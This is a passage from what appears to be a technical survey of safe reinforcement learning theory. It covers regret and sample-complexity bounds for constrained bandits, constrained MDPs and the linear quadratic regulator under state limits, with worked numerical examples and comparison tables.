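|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | τ − 0.01 | τ − 0.01 |
| Rich | 1.00 | τ + 0.02 | τ + 0.02 |
| Doubtful | 0.71 | τ + 0.02 | τ − 0.01 |

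In the first environment, the best blend is two-thirds baseline and one-third rich, which earns 0.67 per round. In the second, the doubtful ingredient is safe and can replace the baseline, which raises the reward to 0.81. A learner that never tests the doubtful ingredient would lose 0.14 per round in the second environment, so testing is necessary. The ingredient's two possible costs differ by 0.03, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.03² ≈ 1,100 tries. In the first environment, each of those tries uses slack that the rich ingredient could have used, and earns 0.29 less. The total loss is a few hundred, in line with the guaranteed 238.

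Regret becomes linear when the margin is about as small as 1/√T. At a margin of 4.66/√T, the theorem guarantees a regret of at least (1 − r0)·T/457, so the average loss per round no longer shrinks as the run gets longer. For a million rounds, that margin is 0.0047 and the lower bound on regret is about 1,100. Margins that shrink more slowly also increase regret. If the margin is proportional to T^(−3/8), regret grows at least as fast as T^(3/4), compared with √T for an unrestricted learner.

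### Between the lower and the upper bound

The safety term in this lower bound does not grow with T, so for a fixed margin its share of the regret would become negligible in a long enough run. In the upper bound, the inverse margin multiplies d√T, so the loss from staying safe continues for the whole run. Pacchiano and colleagues left open whether the squared margin in their lower bound is the best possible.

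Stradi and colleagues prove a lower bound using two problems, each with a single state and one limit. Any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T in the first problem must have regret of order √T/ρ in the second, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy stays below the limit.

The special offer gives a numerical example, again with two environments that look alike. Suppose the reward rises from 0.5 at zero prominence to 1 at full prominence, and the cost at full prominence is exactly τ in one environment and τ + 1/√T in the other. With a million rounds and noise of unit variance, that difference of 0.001 is too small to detect reliably. To be safe in both environments at a margin of 0.01, the learner has to keep the prominence at or below 0.01/0.011, or 91%. If the true cost is τ, it loses 0.045 per round, or about 45,000 over the run. Even allowing for a learner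 that guesses right by chance, Pinsker's inequality gives an expected regret of at least about 22,000, almost a hundred times the 238 from the earlier theorem.

The table compares the bounds for d = 5, T = 1,000,000 and r0 = 0.5. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Margin | Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound | Lower bound from the offer example | Order of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
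| 0.1 | 85 | 2,400 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 238 | 22,000 | 255,000 |
| 0.001 | does not apply | 122,000 | 2,500,000 |

A learner that always played the baseline would lose at most 500,000, so the upper bound is uninformative at a margin of 0.001. If the noise and the weights have unit scale, the bound with its constants and logarithms included already exceeds 500,000 at a margin of 0.1.

Simulations show lower regret than that, though they cover only easy baselines. Pacchiano and colleagues tested their algorithm in ten dimensions with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a baseline of zero cost, so the margin equalled the limit. Learning was harder at the smaller limits. At every limit, the algorithm stayed within the limit and had lower regret than an earlier method based on Thompson sampling.

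The main open question is the role of d. The upper bound multiplies the inverse margin by d√T, while the lower bounds multiply it by only √T. A learner with many unknown weights may therefore be giving up d times more performance for safety than it has to.

The baseline's own margin may also matter less than the upper bound suggests. In the offer example the baseline is the safest action, but where safer actions exist, the learner could find one and use it as its new baseline. For limits on expected cost, Stradi and colleagues prove a regret bound that depends on the largest available margin, ρ, and not on the margin of a given baseline. Their algorithm starts without a known safe policy and may break the limit while it looks for one, which takes a number of episodes that does not grow with T. After that it stays within the limit with high probability. Its regret is a one-off loss plus a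 term of order √T/ρ² when ρ is at most 1, leaving out other factors.

### Allowing small violations

A soft constraint removes the dependence on the margin. Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm R-COLTS needs no safe action, and it works even if no action is strictly inside the limit. In each round it draws about log T noisy versions of the weights, solves the optimization problem for each, and plays the solution with the highest predicted reward. Its regret and total violation are both of order √(d³T).

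In the offer example, a learner under a soft constraint can set the prominence to 100%. If the true cost is τ, it loses no reward and stays within the limit. If the true cost is τ + 0.001, it exceeds the limit by 0.001 in each of a million rounds, for a total violation of 1,000. At a margin of 0.01, a learner under a hard constraint gives up about 45,000 units of reward to rule out that violation.

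Making the violation negligible brings back the dependence on the margin ρ. Gangrade and Saligrama cite an earlier result that the larger of regret and total violation is at least of order √T, whatever the problem. If the action set has flat sides and corners, regret under a soft constraint can grow as slowly as log²T, but the total violation must then be of order √T. Conversely, Stradi and colleagues prove that an algorithm that keeps its violation below order √T may have to lose √T/ρ in reward. A learner that is allowed a small fixed total violation can therefore do without a known safe action, but it can't avoid the factor of 1/ρ.

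Whether a soft constraint is acceptable depends on how harm grows with the size of the violation. For Zonlex, a complaint rate of 2.001 is hardly worse than 2. But a bound on total violation does not limit the violation in any single round, and a learner without a safe action may go far over the limit in its first few tries, which are the ones that matter for a drug dose.

### Limits that change during learning

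So far the cost weights have stayed fixed. If an adversary can change both rewards and costs from round to round, no algorithm can guarantee, even with a soft constraint, that both its regret and its total violation grow more slowly than T. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009).

A small example shows the difficulty. A learner has 1,000 rounds and may incur a total cost of 500. It can play a bold action or a fallback that earns nothing and costs nothing. In each of the first 500 rounds, the bold action earns 0.5 and costs 1. Two things can happen next:

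- The bold action earns nothing and costs nothing for the rest of the run. Playing it in every round would have earned 250 at a cost of exactly 500. To have low regret, the learner must have played it in nearly all of the first 500 rounds.
- The bold action earns 1 and costs 1 for the rest of the run. Playing it half the time throughout would have earned 375 at a cost of 500. A learner that has already spent its 500 has earned only 250. It must either finish 125 behind or exceed the limit by 125.

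The first 500 rounds are identical in each case, so the learner cannot use them to distinguish the cases. In this example, regret and violation both grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Researchers avoid the impossibility by letting only the rewards be adversarial, while costs come from a fixed distribution. Genalti and colleagues study K separate actions with a hard limit on the expected cost of the learner's random choice. Their algorithm mixes the strategy recommended by an ordinary adversarial bandit method with a known safe strategy. It gives the safe strategy just enough weight for the mixture to meet the limit under the most pessimistic plausible costs. As the cost estimates improve, that weight shrinks towards zero.

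Their lower bound separates the loss caused by safety from the loss caused by ordinary learning. Leaving out constants, it is

D√T/ρ + √(ωT),

where ρ is the safe strategy's margin, D is the typical difference per round between its reward and that of the best safe strategy, and ω measures how far the best safe strategy is from perfect rewards. With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, the safety term is 5,000 if D is 0.5 and 500 if D is 0.05. D is a root mean square, so gains in some rounds do not cancel losses in others. A safe strategy that earns as much as the best one over the whole run, but at different times, still leads to a large safety term.

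The algorithm's regret has the same two parts, but the inverse margin multiplies both. Genalti and colleagues conjecture that a better algorithm or analysis could remove this factor from the second part, so that a small margin would increase the loss from safety but not the loss from ordinary learning.

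## Keeping long-run costs within a budget

Each choice a delivery robot makes on a trip affects the situation in which it makes the next. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the robot is in one of S states at each step and takes one of A actions. It receives a reward and incurs a cost, both between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on its state and action. The learner does not know these transition probabilities and has to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a budget C.

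Some tasks end after H steps. In a task with no fixed end, the totals are kept finite by multiplying a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. No total can then exceed 1/(1−γ), which is used in place of the number of steps. For γ = 0.9, it is 10.

A budget makes the problem harder even when the transition probabilities are known. Without a budget, some best policy takes one fixed action in each state, and a planner can find it by working backwards from the last step. In a CMDP, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as when Zonlex shows page C to one visitor in nine, and the planner can't rely on working backwards, as Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE*. Whether a risky shortcut is worth taking depends on how much of the budget the rest of the trip uses, and the planner doesn't yet have that information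 when it works backwards.

### Small violations or none

Researchers hold the learner's final policy to one of two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, its expected reward must be within ε of that of the best policy that meets the budget C, and its expected cost may be as high as C + ε. Strict feasibility has the same reward requirement, but the expected cost must not exceed C. Both standards allow the learner to fail with a small probability, and neither restricts what it does while collecting data.

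Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data relaxed and strict feasibility each require if the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, the same as a task with no budget. Strict feasibility takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²), where the Slater constant ζ is how far the lowest expected cost of any policy falls below C. They also proved a lower bound for strict feasibility that matches this up to constants and logarithms.

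The two results differ by a factor of 1/f², where f = ζ(1−γ) is the slack fraction, the Slater constant ζ as a share of the largest possible total. The table applies this to a task with 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Slack fraction f | ζ | Samples if small violations are acceptable | Samples if they are not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 80,000 | 320,000 | 4 |
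| 0.1 | 1 | 80,000 | 8 million | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 80,000 | 800 million | 10,000 |

In the last row, relaxed feasibility lets the policy exceed the budget by 1, which is ten times the margin by which the lowest-cost policy stays under it. A designer who could accept only a much smaller violation would have to choose a smaller ε, and would then need more data under relaxed feasibility too.

### Why the cost needs a more precise estimate than the reward

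Vaswani and colleagues explain the difference with a two-action bandit. They state the limit as a minimum on a second reward, which works the same way as a budget on cost. Suppose the budget is C, a fast route earns a reward of 1/(1−γ) at a cost of C + ζ, and a slow route earns nothing at a cost of C − ζ. The best policy takes each route half the time, so its average cost is exactly C and its average reward is half of 1/(1−γ).

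Suppose the learner knows everything exactly except the cost of the slow route, which it overestimates by ε′. To keep its estimated cost within the budget, it must take the slow route with probability ζ/(2ζ − ε′), or about 1/2 + ε′/(4ζ). It loses about ε′/(4ζ(1−γ)) in reward. To keep this loss below ε, it must estimate the cost with an error of order ε(1−γ)ζ.

For γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, the best policy earns 5. A learner that overestimates the slow route's cost by 0.2 takes that route 56% of the time and loses 0.56. If ζ were 0.1, an error of 0.02 would cause the same loss. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.5, the learner could keep the even split despite the 0.2 error, because the split's estimated cost is only 0.1 above the budget.

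The same argument works for policies with many steps. The learner can aim for a budget of C − Δ so that errors in its model do not push the true cost above C. It can meet that budget by following the lowest-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise, which loses at most Δ/(ζ(1−γ)) in reward. To keep the loss below ε, Δ can be at most ε(1−γ)ζ, and the model has to predict costs to within Δ. With N samples for each state and action, its predictions are off by about 1/√(N(1−γ)³). Setting this error equal to ε(1−γ)ζ gives N = 1/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²), which is Vaswani and colleagues' result for each of the SA state-action pairs.

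The algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities from the samples. It then tightens the budget by ε(1−γ)ζ/20 for strict feasibility, or loosens it by 3ε/8 for relaxed feasibility. To find a policy for the new budget, it sets a penalty for each unit of cost and finds the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. It raises the penalty if the policy's cost in the estimated model is above the new budget, and lowers it if the cost is below. After many repetitions, it returns a random mix of all the policies it has found. The designer does not have to know ζ, because on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two.

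### The problems that make strict feasibility hard

The proof of the lower bound uses one CMDP and SA variants of it, each of which changes a single transition probability. In all of them, the agent follows a branching path to one of many junctions. There it can enter a state that gives a reward at every step until the agent randomly leaves, or go somewhere that gives no reward but helps it meet the limit. In each variant, one action in one of the rewarding states lets the agent stay there slightly longer.

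That longer stay adds reward of only order ε(1−γ)ζ, so a learner without a budget could ignore it. But it also brings the rewarding state closer to meeting the limit, so the agent needs the unrewarded place less often, and the best achievable reward rises by order ε. A learner under strict feasibility therefore has to check all SA combinations for a difference that would otherwise be too small to matter.

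The theorem applies when γ is close to 1 and ε is small, and it describes the worst case. In the example with two routes, for γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, one more unit of budget would be worth 5 units of reward. If the fast route earned only 1 more than the slow one, a unit of budget would be worth 0.5, and the same error in the cost would lose a tenth as much reward. Strict feasibility needs far more data only when the last part of the budget adds a lot of reward.

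### Learning without a simulator, without an end, or under several limits

A robot learning on real streets can sample an action's result only in states it has reached. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that this restriction does not change the order of the bound. For tasks of H steps, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. Strict feasibility again takes 1/f² times as many, with f = ζ/H. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 1 and ζ = 1, that is 80,000 episodes for relaxed feasibility and 8 million for strict.

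The result for relaxed feasibility matches the lower bound for tasks with no budget. For strict feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang compare their result with Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound for discounted tasks with a simulator. Their algorithm also keeps the total budget violation during learning below a constant. But single episodes may still exceed the budget, and the measure lets episodes under the budget offset those over it.

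Some systems, such as a sensor network with a limit on average power, run indefinitely and must keep their average cost per step within a limit. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study this case with a simulator. Let M be the sum of the time a policy may take to settle into the states it keeps revisiting and the largest effect the starting state can have on total reward or cost. If a condition on the variance of the totals holds, relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SAM/ε² samples and strict feasibility SAM/(ε²ζ²). Here ζ is already an average per step, so with a margin of 0.1, strict feasibility again takes a hundred times as much data as relaxed feasibility.

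Wei and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for methods that sample every state and action equally often. For methods that choose their samples as they go, the lower bound includes only the effect of the starting state, but it also contains the factor 1/ζ².

The algorithm returns a random mix of policies, and the user draws one and follows it forever. The mix meets the limit on average, but the policy drawn may exceed it for as long as the system runs. This may be acceptable for a company that draws a separate policy for each of its thousands of devices, but not for a hospital with only one device.

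A robot might also have separate budgets for damage, energy and noise. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends Vaswani and colleagues' method to d budgets. The data its algorithm needs grows in proportion to d under relaxed feasibility and to d³ under strict feasibility, which is a factor of 3 or 27 for the robot's three budgets. These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need less.

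### Keeping every episode within the budget

Strict feasibility would let a robot exceed its damage budget on every trip until it returns its final policy. To prevent this, a designer has to limit the policies the robot follows while it learns. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways researchers have done so.

The loosest measure of violation adds up the difference between expected cost and budget over all episodes. A robot with a budget of 5 could then alternate between trips with expected costs of 7 and 3, and its total violation would be zero. A stricter measure adds up only the amounts by which episodes exceed the budget, so the same robot would have a total violation of 1,000 after 1,000 trips. Efroni and colleagues' 2020 OptCMDP algorithm keeps both its regret and this stricter total at about H²√(S²AK) over K episodes.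 The strictest requirement is that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget. A single trip can still cost more than 5, because this requirement limits only the average.

The learner again needs a safe baseline to meet the strictest requirement. The main algorithms assume that the learner knows the baseline policy and its expected cost. In the bounds below, m is the baseline's safety margin.

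As in safe linear bandits, these algorithms use optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. But here the cost estimates must also allow for uncertainty about where actions lead. Early in learning, the uncertainty is so large that even the baseline can fail the safety check, although the learner knows it is safe. The learner must then follow the baseline and collect data. Bura and colleagues show that on the order of S²AH⁴/m² such episodes are enough. For 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 640,000 episodes if m = 5 and 16 million if m = 1.

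In tasks with too many states to list, the learner describes states and actions by numerical features. Some bandit algorithms avoid the initial wait by ensuring that a known safe action always passes the check. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that this method is hard to extend to tasks with many states because the limit applies to whole policies, which may be complicated nonlinear functions of the features.

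*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, which follows the baseline until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. It then picks the most promising policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget. Bura and colleagues' DOPE also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, which encourages exploration. Yu and colleagues' DOPE+ uses a tighter estimate of how far errors in the transition probabilities can change the total cost. They also corrected a small error in DOPE, whose safety term could rise as data came in even though the proof requires that it never rise.

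The table compares the regret bounds for the same small task over 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible loss over those episodes is 1 billion.

| Algorithm | Order of regret | m = 5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/m | 358 million | 1,789 million |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/m | 80 million | 400 million |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/m | 25 million | 126 million |
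| Lower bound with no budget | H^1.5·√(SAK) | 2.8 million | 2.8 million |

When the baseline's margin m is a fixed share of H, DOPE+'s regret bound exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of order √S. But that lower bound doesn't account for safety, so it can't show how much of the regret at small margins is unavoidable. The margin may matter less than these three bounds imply, because in Zuo and Stradi's matching bounds it affects only a one-off loss.

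Bura and colleagues also compared the algorithms in simulations, averaging 20 runs. In one task, a wireless base station streams media to a device and may use its fast service for an average of at most five steps in ten. The baseline used only a fifth of that budget. OptCMDP's regret levelled off fastest, but it far exceeded the limit during learning. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded it. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to the square-root rate. OptPess-LP had still not explored enough by then, and its regret kept growing linearly. Less cautious baselines lowered DOPE's regret only slightly.

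Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a second algorithm for a learner that knows a safe policy exists but does not have one. The algorithm starts with a tightened budget and relaxes it as the model improves. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but the constant can be very large. For the small task with a margin of 1, the constant's main term is about 3.2 billion units of cost, again ignoring constant factors and logarithms. With a budget of 5, an episode can overspend by at most 5, so even a learner that overspent by that much in every episode would take 640 million episodes to reach that total.

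### Exploring safely before the reward is known

The learner in these algorithms loses reward whenever it follows a mediocre baseline. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the learner explores without any reward and must then find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward the user specifies, without collecting more data. Following the baseline during exploration therefore uses up episodes but loses no reward.

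*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) requires every exploration episode to stay within a limit on expected cost. It assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin κ, and scales rewards and costs so that neither totals more than 1 in any episode. In each episode, the algorithm considers only policies that pass a pessimistic safety check and follows the one its model is most uncertain about. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

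This also teaches the learner about policies it may never follow. A policy that chooses at random between the baseline and an unsafe policy can be safe if it chooses the unsafe one rarely enough, and it still reaches every state the unsafe policy reaches. If the model predicts the results of this mixture accurately, it also predicts those of the unsafe policy, though less precisely.

Without a safety limit, exploration takes on the order of HS²A/ε² episodes. With a limit during exploration only, it takes

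(HS²A/ζ²)·(1/ε² + 1/κ²).

For fixed margins, the number of episodes grows at the same order in ε with or without the safety requirement, so Huang and colleagues conclude that safety hardly increases the amount of data. In the small task with ζ = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the requirement raises the number of episodes from 160 million to about 646 million. Nearly all of that fourfold increase comes from ζ, and the baseline's margin κ adds only 1%. With κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the number rises from 1.6 million to 646 million, about 400 times as many, because the learner uses most of the episodes to confirm that it can safely leave the baseline.

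The factor 1/ζ² is the same as the one for strict feasibility with totals scaled to 1. It is 100 at a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01. If the final policy must also satisfy a new limit that the user specifies only after exploration, the bound on the main term is multiplied by a second such factor. With both margins at 0.1, the bound is 10,000 times as large as without any limits.

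## Controlling a linear system within limits on its state

If a room must stay between 17 and 23 °C, the limit applies at every step, whereas a robot with a budget for a whole trip can choose when to use it. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give room temperature as a simple example of a problem with limits at every step.

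Suppose the target is 20 °C, and let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above it. Let u be the heating power, with negative values for cooling. An hour later the deviation is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t),

where a is the share of the deviation that remains after an hour, b is the number of degrees that one unit of power adds, and w is a random disturbance, such as a draught. Each hour costs q·x² for discomfort and r·u² for energy. Choosing u to minimise the total cost is called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem. For a drone, x and u become lists of numbers, and a and b become matrices.

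If a and b are known and the state has no limits, the best policy is a linear controller, u = −K·x, where K is a fixed number. A learner that does not know a and b has to estimate them while it runs the system. Its regret is its total cost minus that of the best allowed controller.

### What learning costs without limits

In a room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, a controller with K = 0.8 halves the expected deviation every hour, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. It would do the same in a room with a = 1 and b = 0.625, so a learner that always uses K = 0.8 can never tell the two rooms apart. For q = 1.76 and r = 1, the best K is 0.8 in the first room and about 0.89 in the second. The learner has to depart from this controller sometimes to find out which room it is in.

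Suppose the agent adds random power with variance v in every hour. This adds about vT to the total cost over T hours. After t hours, the squared error in the agent's estimates is about 1/(vt). Because the cost is at its minimum at the best K, a small error in the estimates raises the hourly cost only in proportion to the square of the error. Over the run, these increases add up to about 1/v, ignoring logarithms. The two costs balance at v = 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T.

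Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, although others had conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as log T. The proof uses alternative systems that look alike under the original controller, as the two rooms do. With n state variables and m inputs, the best possible regret is of order √(m²nT), and adding random noise to the controller that looks best so far achieves it.

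### Adding limits

Once the state must stay within limits, there is no longer a formula for the best controller, even when the system is known. Researchers therefore compare the learner with the best controller in a simpler class, usually the linear controllers that never break the limits.

In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) start with rough estimates of the dynamics and bounds on their errors. Their method computes a controller that respects the limits for every system within those bounds and every disturbance up to a known size. It adds bounded random noise to the inputs, collects data, and computes a better controller from the new estimates. In their simulations, tighter limits left room for less noise. The estimation error is inversely proportional to the size of the noise, so with half the noise the learner needs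 about four times as much data for the same accuracy.

Dean and colleagues bound the cost of the final controller, and later papers credit their method with regret of order T^(2/3) over T steps. The reason is the same as in Amani and colleagues' safe linear bandit. If the best controller runs up to a limit, the buffer that the learner keeps for estimation errors raises the cost in proportion to the error rather than its square. Without limits, a learner that explored for N steps would have total regret of only about N + T/N, which is smallest at N = √T. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is again 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

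Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, prove the rate T^(2/3) for a learner that keeps improving its controller during a single uninterrupted run. The learner works in episodes that double in length, and in each one it first explores by adding noise, then stops adding it. Without the noise-free phase, their analysis would give only T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million steps.

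A sudden switch between two controllers can break a limit even if each is safe when used throughout, because the current state still depends on inputs from the old controller. Li and colleagues' algorithm moves in small steps from the old controller to an intermediate one that satisfies both the old and the new safety requirements, and from there to the new controller.

### Tight limits and loose limits

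Schiffer and Janson study systems with one state variable and one input, and use truncated linear controllers. Such a controller applies u = −K·x unless that would put the expected next state outside the limits, in which case it applies the input that puts that state at the limit.

Suppose the expected deviation may be at most 1 degree and the room is now 3 degrees too warm. With K = 0.8, the controller would apply 2.4 units of cooling, and the expected deviation would be 1.5 degrees. To meet the limit, it applies 3.4 units instead, which brings the expected deviation to 1 degree if a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. In the other room, the same input brings it to 0.875 degrees. The two rooms now respond differently, so enforcing the limit gives the learner information it would otherwise have had to add noise to get. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". If it happens often enough, the estimation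 error after t steps falls to about 1/√t with no extra loss of reward from exploring. Even if each step loses reward in proportion to the error, the total loss over T steps is only of order √T.

How often the controller needs a correction depends on the size of the disturbances. With K = 0.8, the correction begins when the deviation exceeds 2 degrees, and the deviation can reach at most 1 degree plus the largest disturbance. If no disturbance exceeds 1 degree, the controller never needs a correction and the limit has no effect. If disturbances often reach 1.5 degrees, it needs corrections regularly. The 2024 paper proves a √T bound when the disturbances are large relative to the limits, but only a T^(2/3) bound in general.

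A year later, Schiffer and Janson (2025), in the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved √T for truncated linear controllers whatever the size of the disturbances. Their algorithm explores for about √T steps, which is 1,000 steps in a run of a million, and leaves an error of about T^(−1/4), or 0.03. It then works out which of two cases applies:

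- **Loose limits.** The largest disturbance is too small to trigger corrections, or exceeds the threshold by no more than about 0.03. The algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller and corrects it where necessary. At most about 3% of steps need a correction, and each correction costs about 0.03, so a million steps cost about 1,000 in total.
- **Tight limits.** Corrections occur in a constant share of steps. The algorithm learns from them at the faster rate, and regret is again of order √T.

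The limits are therefore either tight enough to speed up learning or so loose that they hardly matter.

Truncated controllers are also a harder benchmark than linear ones. If the disturbances have no maximum size, the only linear controller that always keeps the expected state within the limits has K = a/b, which is meant to cancel every deviation in a single step. In the first room, that means K = 1.8. With normally distributed disturbances of variance 1, its cost is 5 per hour, compared with about 3.3 for the truncated controller with K = 0.8. Over a million hours the difference is about 1.7 million, far more than √T (1,000) or T^(2/3) (10,000). A regret bound against a poor benchmark, such as this linear controller, does not include this continuing loss. It is an open question whether a learner can achieve √T, or even T^(2/3), regret against the best of all safe controllers.

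### Limits for every disturbance and limits with a set probability

Both Dean and colleagues and Li and colleagues use robust constraints, which must hold for every disturbance up to a known maximum size. When such a maximum exists, Schiffer and Janson's limit on the expected state is equivalent to a robust constraint in one dimension. For example, if no disturbance exceeds 1.5 degrees, keeping the expected deviation within 1 degree is the same as keeping the actual deviation within 2.5 degrees. But normally distributed disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can satisfy a robust constraint on the state.

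A chance constraint instead sets the probability with which the limit must hold at each step. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) proves regret of order √T in any number of dimensions under chance constraints. If the disturbances are normally distributed, the constraint becomes a limit on variance. For the room to have at most a 1% chance of exceeding 23 °C, the variance of its temperature must be at most about 1.66. When the disturbances have variance 1, the controller with K = 0.8 gives a temperature variance of 1.33, which is within the limit.

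Their algorithm therefore plans in terms of the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of all states and inputs and the relations between them. After an initial period of random exploration, it makes a new plan each time a measure of the information in its data has doubled:

1. It estimates the dynamics, leaving out the most recent steps. This keeps the current controller independent of the latest disturbances, so the algorithm can still treat the state as normally distributed.
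2. It finds the cheapest covariance that meets the limits under the most favourable dynamics the data allow.
3. It scales this plan back towards a known safe controller until even a pessimistic estimate meets the limits, as in safe linear bandits.
4. It moves from the old plan to the new one gradually, covering about 1/√T of the remaining distance at each step.

The guarantee is weaker than a robust one. If the room is allowed a 1% probability of exceeding 23 °C each hour, it may do so about 10,000 times in a million hours. To expect no more than one breach in that time, a designer would have to lower the allowed probability to one in a million. Hutchinson and colleagues' regret bound contains a factor that grows as a power of the inverse of this probability. Even if the power is only 1, the stricter requirement makes the bound 10,000 times as large.

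The table shows the best proven rates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Order of regret | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | √T | 1,000 |
| One dimension, limit on the expected state | √T | 1,000 |
| Several dimensions, chance constraints | √T | 1,000 |
| Several dimensions, robust constraints | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Nobody has proved that robust constraints in several dimensions require more than √T. The lower bound of √T carries over from the problem without limits, because a sufficiently loose limit never has any effect. The best possible rate therefore lies between √T and the known upper bound. Schiffer and Janson point out that the one-dimensional proof is hard to extend partly because a single input may not bring the state back within its limits. A drone's motors, for example, change its speed first and its position only later.

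### What the rates say about the cost of safety

For several years, safety seemed to multiply regret by ten over a million steps. Better algorithms and proofs have since removed that factor in two of the three constrained settings. The problem without limits has a similar history. Simchowitz and Foster recount that a computationally efficient method reached T^(2/3) regret in 2018, and that others soon found efficient methods with √T. An upper bound describes what one algorithm can guarantee, so a bound above the unconstrained rate does not prove that safety raises regret. That requires a lower bound above the unconstrained rate, such as Stradi and colleagues' bound of √T/ρ for bandits.

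Even if the rates are equal, safety may still reduce performance. Hutchinson and colleagues' bound also grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the safety margin of the known safe controller. If that power is 1, a margin of 0.01 raises the figure for a million steps from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of dimensions can matter even more. For a drone with 12 state variables and 4 inputs, the optimal rate without limits gives about 14,000, while Li and colleagues' bound exceeds 400 million. It is unknown how much of that difference comes from safety and how much from a loose proof.

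### What the learner must have at the start

The most important assumption is that the learner already has a stabilising controller, meaning one that makes deviations die out, and that this controller meets the limits with some margin. In a room with a = 0.9, deviations die out even without control. In a system with a = 1.5, an uncontrolled deviation of 1 would grow to about 58 in ten steps, so the learner would break its limits long before it had useful estimates.

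The results depend on several other conditions:

- The learner has some prior knowledge of the dynamics. Dean and colleagues state that no safety guarantee is possible without it. Li and colleagues' regret bound requires the initial uncertainty to use up no more than a quarter of the safety margin on the state.
- The dynamics are linear, and the learner observes the whole state.
- The disturbances are independent from step to step. They must be bounded for robust constraints, while Hutchinson and colleagues require a normal distribution with known covariance that affects every state variable.
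- The run is long enough. In Hutchinson and colleagues' theorem, the minimum length also grows as the margin shrinks.
- For Li and colleagues' method, the system starts close to its target. It can keep a drone near a point in the wind, but another method has to fly it there.

Dean and colleagues simulated an object whose input changes its speed, with limits on position, speed and input. When the error in the estimated dynamics was 0.05 or more, the robust problem in their cost guarantee had no solution. At 0.03 or less, the extra cost of robustness was close to zero. In this example, the accuracy of the estimates mainly affected whether a guarantee was possible.

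## Learning where one mistake cannot be undone

If a controller lets a room exceed its temperature limit once, the room can cool down again and little comfort is lost, but a drone that hits a wall may never fly again. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if, once the agent has entered it, regret must grow in proportion to the length of the run.

Kosoy's example has two actions. In one environment, action a earns 1 in every round, while action b moves the agent to a state where it earns nothing forever. In the other environment, the actions swap roles. If an agent chooses a first with probability p, its expected loss over T rounds is about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so it is at least about T/2 in one of them.

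In the earlier pairs of look-alike environments, each wrong choice did little harm, so the learner could make many of them and combine the evidence, but here it cannot undo even the first one.

### What ordinary guarantees assume

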